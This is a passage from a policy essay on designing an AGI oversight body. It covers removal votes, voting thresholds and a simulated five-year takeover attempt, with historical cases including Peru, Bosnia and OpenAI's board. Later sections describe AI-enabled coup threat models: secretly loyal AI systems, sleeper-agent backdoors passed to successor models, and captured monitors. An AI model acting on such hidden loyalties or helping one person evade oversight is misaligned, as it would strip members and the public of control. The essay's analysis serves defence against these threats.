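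The trial testimony also needs some caution, because both sides were fighting over who should control OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used the former insiders' statements to attack Altman's credibility. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of the company and for it to pass to his children when he died.

The lesson about procedure is the same whether or not Altman deceived the board. Either the board failed to remove a leader who had deceived it, or four directors nearly destroyed the company over a misunderstanding that a hearing might have cleared up.

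### How often removal succeeds

Success rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Kathryn Hochstetler's *Rethinking Presidentialism* (2006) covers South America's elected presidents from 1978 to 2003. Civilian opponents tried to force out 40 per cent of them before their terms ended, and 23 per cent of all the presidents lost office early, so more than half of the serious challenges succeeded. Large street protests decided the outcome more often than action in the legislature alone.

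Formal votes to remove a leader produce very different results from country to country. The US House of Representatives has impeached presidents four times, but the Senate has never convicted one. In 2021, 57 of 100 senators voted to convict Donald Trump, ten fewer than the constitution required. South Korea's National Assembly has impeached three presidents, and the Constitutional Court removed two of them. In Britain, Conservative members of parliament held three confidence votes under the party's 1998 rules. They removed Iain Duncan Smith in 2003. Theresa May won her vote in 2018 and Boris Johnson won his in 2022, but each left office within eight months.

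These figures cannot predict how often a committee would succeed. Opponents usually wait until they think they can win, and some leaders resign before a vote to remove them, as Richard Nixon did in 1974.

Peru is the clearest example of a removal procedure that withstood a leader's attempt to block it. On 7 December 2022, hours before Congress was due to vote on his removal, President Pedro Castillo announced that he was dissolving it and would rule by decree. The armed forces and police said they would not support him. Congress met anyway and removed him with 101 of a possible 130 votes, more than the 87 required. The vice-president took office that afternoon, and police detained Castillo. Each institution knew what the constitution required and could see that the others knew it too. Even so, dozens of people died in the protests that followed.

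### Removal by a faction

Peru also shows what can happen when removal is too easy. Its Congress may dismiss a president for "permanent moral incapacity", a phrase vague enough to cover almost anything, and the country had seven presidents between July 2016 and the end of 2025. In 2012, Paraguay's Congress impeached and removed President Fernando Lugo in little more than a day, giving his lawyers two hours to present his defence.

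Australian parties had a similar problem between 2010 and 2018, when four prime ministers lost their posts to rivals in their own parties. Both main parties responded by making it harder to remove a sitting prime minister.

A faction can also replace a leader who shares power with one who does not. According to Torigian, Mao Zedong's successor in China, Hua Guofeng, took consultation seriously. Yet in October 1976 he had four leading radicals, the Gang of Four, arrested without a vote of the full Politburo. Torigian explains that Hua feared he would lose in the Central Committee, which approved the purge nine months later. Deng Xiaoping, who had the army's respect and little interest in sharing power, then worked to push Hua out, at one point meeting dozens of people while Hua was abroad. Advisers urged Hua to resist, but he chose not to put the party through another struggle.

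A simple calculation shows the trade-off in choosing what majority to require. Suppose a chair has eight colleagues, each with a 75 per cent chance of voting to remove a bad chair and a 25 per cent chance of voting to remove a good one, independently of the others. Now suppose a bad chair has three allies who always vote against removal, or a good chair faces a faction of three who always vote for it.

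| Votes needed out of eight | Bad chair removed, no allies | Bad chair removed, three allies | Good chair removed, no faction | Good chair removed, faction of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 89% | 24% | 3% | 37% |
| Six | 68% | 0% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Seven | 37% | 0% | Under 0.1% | 2% |

Of these three options, only a majority of five can remove a chair with three loyal allies, but it also gives a faction of three a good chance of removing an innocent chair. An AGI body could reduce that danger by making removal less rewarding for the faction. The next member in the rotation would become chair automatically, so the faction could not install its own candidate unless that person was already next. The former chair would keep an ordinary key and have the same protection from dismissal as any other member.

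The charter should also require written reasons and 48 hours' notice to every member, including the chair, who could reply before the vote. The chair's emergency powers would stop when the notice went out, because a chair facing removal has the strongest motive to misuse them. If the vote failed, the same members could not call another for several months without new evidence.

### Who has to recognize a removal

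In an AGI body, a removed chair could ignore the vote if engineers and guards kept following the chair's instructions. The charter therefore has to specify what proof of removal each group will accept and what that group must do next.

| Group | What it must do after a valid removal |
|---|---|
| Data-centre operators | Reject the former chair's commands and accept the successor's |
| Custodian of the key shares | Cancel the former chair's administrative access, but leave the ordinary key share alone |
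| Guards and armed forces | Protect the members and refuse orders to reopen or overturn the vote |
| Suppliers of chips and computing power | Keep serving the body, and refuse to move its work to the former chair |

The proof could be a digital notice that any five of the eight other members have signed with their own keys. Operators could check the signatures without judging who was right. The software that controls the machines should apply the same test, so that an engineer loyal to the former chair cannot quietly keep the chair's access open. Someone other than the custodian must also be able to verify the notice, since a captured custodian could otherwise cancel the removal.

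If operators still receive conflicting notices, for instance because someone has stolen a member's key, they should keep essential services running but suspend all training, releases and copying of weights until a court or tribunal named in the charter issues a ruling, preferably within two days. This would help a chair who needed time to find allies, as delay helped Khrushchev in 1957, but the chair could not use the most dangerous systems in the meantime.

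Armed forces are the hardest group to bind, because they answer to governments rather than to the body. An international treaty could require each member government to order its forces in advance to respect a valid notice. In Intelsat for AGI, the guards at the American data centres might have to choose between obeying the treaty and obeying the president.

A national board has even less protection, because no notice it issued could override the president's command of the armed forces. If the president were misusing AGI, only impeachment or the next election could remove them, and both would depend on soldiers and officials recognizing the result.

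The body also cannot force its staff to stay. It could make a mass departure less likely by explaining a removal to staff the day it happens, sharing as much evidence as security allows, and guaranteeing their pay. Its contracts with suppliers should bar them from hiring away whole teams or hosting copies of the body's models. These terms would have made Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff much harder to carry out, though Microsoft might never have agreed to them.

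### Grade: mixed

The grade for removal procedures is *mixed*. They worked in South Korea and Peru because officials, police and soldiers accepted the result. At OpenAI, the directors' vote to remove the chief executive was valid, but it failed because the staff and Microsoft did not accept it. An AGI body should let five of the other eight members remove its chair, name the successor in advance, and rehearse the handover every year with the people who run its machines.

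## How the features combine, what they cost and what AI changes

A leader who runs into one rule will look for a way around it, so other rules have to block those routes. A worked example shows where they do and where a single gap is enough for one person to take control.

### A five-year attempt to take control

Suppose three governments, A, B and C, each appoint three members of a nine-seat body. Major acts need six votes, and an empty seat counts as a vote against. Members serve one nine-year term, and one seat opens each year, in the order A, B, C. The chair passes to a member from another country every two years. The leader comes from country A, starts out as chair, keeps a seat until year seven, and can get A's government to appoint allies.

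| Year | What the leader tries | What happens | Keys the leader controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fills A's vacant seat with an ally | It works | 2 |
| 2 | Declares an emergency after a theft and asks to extend it | Six members will not renew it, so it lapses | 2 |
| End of 2 | Refuses to give up the chair | The handover is automatic, and the machines accept only the successor's commands | 2 |
| 3 | Offers to look after the key shares when their custodian resigns | The charter bars key-holders from that post, even temporarily | 2 |
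| 4 | Fills A's next vacancy and accuses a critic from C of misconduct | The ally gets the seat, but an outside tribunal keeps the critic in office | 3 |
| 5 | Lobbies B's government over its vacant seat | B chooses its own candidate | 3 |

After five years the leader has three keys, but needs four to block and six to act. The cases that follow each drop one rule and keep the others.

| Missing rule | What follows |
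|---|---|
| Independent appointers | If A fills every vacancy, the leader can block in year three and has six keys in year five |
| Staggered terms | Little changes while B stays independent. If B gives way and the other eight terms all end together in year five, the leader goes from one key to six in a day |
| Rotation | The leader still has only three keys, but controls the agenda, the staff and the emergency powers for all five years |
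| Sunset clause | Ending the emergency takes six of the other seven members, so two who hesitate can keep it going |
| Bar on combined offices | As acting custodian, the leader can make enough extra key shares in year three to unlock the weights alone |
| Protection from dismissal | The chair can dismiss four critics in year one. The remaining five cannot approve anything, and the replacements know what happened to their predecessors |
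| Removal procedure | If the leader ignores the handover date, guards and operators have no agreed way to tell whom to obey |

Removing the ban on combined offices does the most damage, because whoever controls the key shares no longer needs votes. Removing staggered terms does the least damage until a second government gives in to the leader. If B gave in during year five under staggered terms, the leader's side would gain a fourth key that year, a fifth in year eight and the sixth in year eleven, long after the leader's own term had ended.

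Some rules fail completely unless they are combined with another rule. Staggered terms do not protect a body if the person who fills vacancies can also create them. If one person chose the first members, protecting them from dismissal keeps that person's followers in office. An expiry date works only if the leader did not choose the people who vote on renewal. Otherwise renewal becomes a formality, as it did in Germany in 1937. Rotation requires a procedure for removing a chair who refuses to leave.

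All the other rules also depend on the rule for amending the charter. If six votes can amend it, six allies can repeal the other rules, so amendments should also need the consent of the appointing governments.

The example favors the rules because it assumes that the tribunal is honest and the operators follow the charter. In the historical cases, most leaders got their way by frightening or winning over people in those positions.

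### The price of needing six votes

Rules that make it hard for one person to act also make it hard for the whole body to act. Suppose each member, independently of the others, has an 80 per cent chance of being available and willing to approve a justified act, and a 30 per cent chance of mistakenly approving a harmful one. The formula for the chance of capturing seats, applied to votes instead, gives these results:

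| Votes needed out of nine | Justified act passes | Harmful act passes |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 98% | 10% |
| Six | 91% | 2.5% |
| Seven | 74% | 0.4% |
| Eight | 44% | Under 0.1% |
| Nine | 13% | Under 0.1% |

Requiring eight votes instead of six nearly eliminates harmful approvals, which were already rare, but blocks more than half of the justified ones. Even with six, delays add up, and a project that needs ten justified approvals in a year has only a 41 per cent chance of getting all ten at the first vote.

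Empty seats further reduce the chance of finding six votes for a justified act, to 80 per cent with one vacancy and 58 per cent with two. The leader in the example cannot block anything alone, but if that group of three opposes a justified act, all six of the other members must approve it, which happens only 26 per cent of the time. A minority can therefore obstruct a body even when it is smaller than the formal blocking number.

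If members are asleep or travelling, the body can vote again the next day, but repeated votes do not help if members have lasting reasons to disagree.

### Bosnia's three presidents

Bosnia and Herzegovina has had a three-member presidency since a peace agreement ended its war in 1995. Voters in one part of the country, the Federation, elect a Bosniak and a Croat, and voters in the other, Republika Srpska, elect a Serb. The constitution, in English in Constitute Project's *Bosnia and Herzegovina 1995 (rev. 2009)* (1995), requires the three members to seek consensus but lets two of them decide if that fails.

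The outvoted member then has three days to declare that the decision harms a vital interest of the territory that elected them. The declaration goes to legislators from the member's own side. A Serb member's goes to the assembly of Republika Srpska, and a Bosniak or Croat member's goes to the delegates of the same group in the Federation's upper house. If two-thirds of those legislators confirm the declaration within ten days, the decision does not take effect.

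A member therefore cannot veto a decision alone. Avaz's *No majority for Dodik's veto in RSNA* reports that the Serb member Milorad Dodik once objected to five decisions, and all five stood because his own assembly declined to back him. But Sarač's *The Vital Interest of the Entity as a Mechanism of the Blockade* treats the same veto as a way to obstruct the country's path towards European and Atlantic institutions.

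None of the three members has come to dominate the others, but the presidency often fails to do its job. The Express Tribune reported that quarrels between the members kept them from appointing a prime minister after the October 2018 election. In December 2025 a committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, urged the presidency to submit its overdue list of candidates for a European judgeship. In June 2026, five months into the year, the members failed to adopt a proposed budget for that year, as FENA's *BiH Presidency fails to adopt 2026 state institutions budget proposal* (2026) reports.

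Parliament has a similar problem. Its upper house has 15 delegates, five from each of the three peoples, and needs at least three from each to hold a session, so three delegates from the same people can block it by staying away. OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026) counts ten sessions in six months that walkouts prevented or cut short, and only two that delegates completed. The country has met the deadline for adopting its state budget five times in 25 years.

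Such deadlock creates demand for someone who can decide alone. The High Representative, a foreign official who oversees the peace agreement, began as a monitor and adviser. OSW (2025), a Polish think tank, explains that the post gained much wider authority, known as the "Bonn Powers", after two years because the agreement was making too little progress. High Representatives used these powers to introduce a common currency, a flag and shared number plates. OSW credits the powers with significant progress in building shared institutions over the first decade.

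The High Representative still steps in. In 2022 he guaranteed temporary funding for state institutions whenever the budget is late. In February 2026, after the finance minister held up money for election technology, he authorized the minister's deputy to release it. These decisions probably helped ordinary Bosnians, but Bosnian voters can't remove the official who made them. If an AGI body deadlocked, the obvious person to step in would be the president or company head it was supposed to restrain.

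Bosnia is an extreme case, because the leaders of Republika Srpska question whether the state should exist. The High Representative, who is a party to the dispute, says the system could work if politicians wanted it to. The current Serb member of the presidency wants foreigners to stop imposing solutions. Most presidency decisions need only two votes, so the threshold alone cannot explain the deadlock. Much of it comes from members answering to rival constituencies. That independence also keeps any one member from taking over, and an AGI body with independent appointers would have to accept some of the same difficulty reaching decisions.

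A charter can at least plan for a deadlock. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recommends laws that keep working when one institution fails, such as a bill that would let AI whistleblowers go directly to a federal court if the Department of Labor did not decide their complaint within 180 days. Spreading authority can also slow down good policies, as the essay acknowledges. An AGI body could let last year's budget continue automatically and send disputes over procedure to a court after 30 days, but it should never treat silence as permission to train or release a system.

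### Different thresholds for different acts

Much of this downside comes from requiring the same number of votes for every decision. A body can instead require few votes to stop an action and many to take an irreversible one.

| Act | Votes out of nine | Chance that a justified act passes |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run or a model | Three | Over 99.9% |
| Approve a budget or a routine repair | Five | 98% |
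| Train or release a system | Six | 91% |
| Publish the weights or change the voting rules | Eight | 44% |

The difference is greatest in an emergency. Suppose each member has an even chance of answering a call at night and agreeing to act. The body would get six votes 25 per cent of the time, but three votes 91 per cent of the time. The low success rate for publishing weights is easier to accept, because the body can still publish them later but can't take them back once it has.

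A low threshold for pauses also has drawbacks. If each member has a 30 per cent chance of mistaking a safe system for a dangerous one, at least three will do so 54 per cent of the time. From year four, the leader in the example could also pause anything with two allies. If restarting takes six votes, all the other members would have to agree, which again happens only 26 per cent of the time. Lowering the restart threshold to five would raise the chance of a restart to 66 per cent. The lower threshold may be sensible for a model that hospitals rely on, but too risky for one that has just tried to escape its controls.

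People will also argue about which category an act belongs to. A chair who wants five votes to be enough to release a new system might describe it as a repair to an old one. The charter could let any three members move a disputed act into the next category up.

### Staff who cannot refuse

The rules have often worked because somebody refused an order. In Peru, for example, the armed forces and police would not support Pedro Castillo when he tried to dissolve Congress. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. They mean systems far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, which would outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

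Their first concern is a workforce of AI systems that obey one person. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who may refuse, resign or talk to journalists. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) adds that human officials have their own duty to obey the law and can go to prison for breaking it. The threat of prison would not deter AI systems, and a single one could eventually do the work of a whole department.

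This threatens the last step of every procedure in a multi-key body, which is carrying out the decision. The leader who refused to hand over the chair in year two failed because the guards and operators followed the charter. If AI systems loyal to the leader did those jobs, a vote by eight members to remove the leader would have no effect.

The leader might not need most of the guards. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a coup as an effort to convince everyone that it has already succeeded. Soldiers who dislike the new ruler still go along if they expect the others to. He suggests that if a tenth of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to one person, and the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, that tenth could be enough. Guards designed to stand aside when orders conflict would therefore be dangerous. They need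 instructions to protect the members until a court decides.

AI staff could also strengthen a committee. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman but failed to keep him out because his employees threatened to leave, which AI systems could not do. If the staff had been AI systems that obeyed the board, the dismissal would probably have lasted. Deciding whom AI staff obey is therefore at least as important as any appointment.

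### Hidden loyalties and private access

An AI system can also serve one person in secret. Forethought describes a chief executive who orders obedient AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, until some of them run government offices or weapons. Researchers have already trained small-scale "sleeper agents" that conceal their aims until a trigger appears. Current versions are crude and take a lot of technical work, so it would be hard to add one to a major model without the company's staff noticing. It would become easier if AI systems did most of the development.

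A hidden loyalty in an AI system would defeat a multi-key body even if no one had captured any of its members. Nine honest members could examine the system without finding the loyalty, approve it unanimously, and hand control to whoever had tampered with it.

The third danger is that one person gets exclusive access to the best systems. Forethought expects leaders to ask for this on grounds of security or productivity, and their staff may find it hard to refuse. A chair with such access could search the charter for loopholes and prepare a different argument for each colleague. Forethought estimates that an AI system could do a month to a year of human thinking in a day. If so, a chair given 48 hours' notice of a removal vote could do the equivalent of two months to two years of preparation, while the other members would have two days.

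### Terms in years, progress in months

The rules in older constitutions rely on an office staying much the same from a person's first year in it to their ninth, which is doubtful in AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results. The table compares that pace with a much slower one, chosen only for illustration.

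| Period | Growth if tasks double every four months | Growth if they double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day emergency | 1.2 times | 1.06 times |
| Two years as chair | 64 times | 4 times |
| Five-year takeover attempt | About 33,000 times | 32 times |
| Nine-year term | About 134 million times | 512 times |

The faster rate probably won't last for nine years. But even at the slower rate, a member would end their term judging systems very different from those they were chosen to oversee.

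Progress may also be accelerating. After eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself, with a lot of uncertainty. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives its own further development, less than a year away.

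There are good reasons for doubt. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply, and that growth between June and October was slower than leading forecasts had predicted. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

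How well a charter's rules work depends partly on how long the decisive period lasts, which is uncertain. Staggered terms and rotation have time to work if it lasts ten years. But if it lasts 18 months, only one or two of nine seats will fall vacant, and a chair with a two-year term will preside throughout. Almost everything would then depend on the first appointments and on the rules that work from the first day, which determine who controls the keys, who can dismiss whom, and what the chair may do alone. A six-month term for the chair would be a precaution with little downside, since former chairs keep their seats.

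### Proposed remedies

Forethought's remedies would add to the older rules. The simplest is to give every key-holder the same models as the chair, on the same day and with the same computing power. Forethought would share planning and strategy tools widely, but restrict weapons research and hacking tools to a few bodies that watch one another. Wider access makes theft or misuse more likely, so the body would have to weigh that danger against the danger of one person having the tools alone.

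A second remedy is to bar AI systems from serving one person. Developers would write into each model's rules that it must follow the law, refuse to help anyone evade security, and refuse to insert hidden loyalties. Several officials would have to approve orders to large groups of military systems. Such rules are difficult to specify because each side in a constitutional crisis claims that the law supports it, and many steps towards a takeover are legal. O'Keefe, who has argued for law-following AI, concedes that clever systems would be good at finding gaps in the law. He therefore proposes that Congress also approve each government system for sensitive work such as criminal investigations or domestic intelligence. The approval could expire, and would become void if officials broke its conditions.

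Buying from several suppliers would keep one compromised company from controlling everything. It fails if all the suppliers use the same company's AI to build their products, and it is impossible if the world has only one AGI project. Forethought therefore advises against centralizing development unless other risks make it necessary. That advice weighs against plans to put a single project under a multi-key body.

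Competition between suppliers also weakens the check that a supplier can provide by refusing a government's demands, because the government can turn to a more willing supplier. All suppliers should therefore have to accept the same limits. Anthropic provided such a check when it refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance for the US Department of Defense. The department tried to label the company a supply-chain risk, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation.

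Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties in the model, its training data and the code that produced it. They could also record a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from all the model's weights that would almost certainly change if even one weight did. If every key-holder kept a copy of the fingerprint, the machines could recalculate it before each use and reveal any tampering since the vote. The fingerprint cannot show that the model was trustworthy when the members approved it. They depend on the audit for that, and the auditors may have weaker AI than the company.

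Nobody has tested these measures at the scale of an AGI project, and Forethought is very uncertain about which specific rules would work. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the rules, but expects them to help anyway because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

### AI that watches the leader

AI could also make a leader easier to restrain. A key-holder with two advisers cannot read every log from a data centre, but an AI system might. It could compare the chair's summary of a test with the raw results, or notice that someone had copied a model overnight. New members would then depend less on a long-serving chief of staff. O'Keefe suggests that AI could produce some of the reports that Congress requires, and Forethought proposes that AI systems automatically alert several outsiders when anyone asks for help with a coup.

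Automatic reports would also ease the free-rider problem among members, because nobody would have to risk their seat by raising the alarm. If a report had already made the facts public, and this reduced what a member would lose by objecting from a quarter to a twentieth of what each would gain from someone objecting, the chance that all nine members stay silent would fall from 21 to 3 per cent.

Current AI systems are better suited to checking a log against a list of permitted actions than to deciding whether a reshuffle or an emergency is part of a power grab. Checking a log has a clear right answer, and AI has improved fastest at tasks of that kind. The second task takes judgement, as does designing new tests for AI systems. When METR asked models to design such tests, its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

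A monitor that reads everything is also well suited to spying on the members. If the chair chooses it, sets its instructions or sees its reports first, it will give the chair more power. Each group of key-holders should be able to run its own monitor, built by a different supplier. The monitors should watch the machines and the people who operate them, not the members' private conversations.
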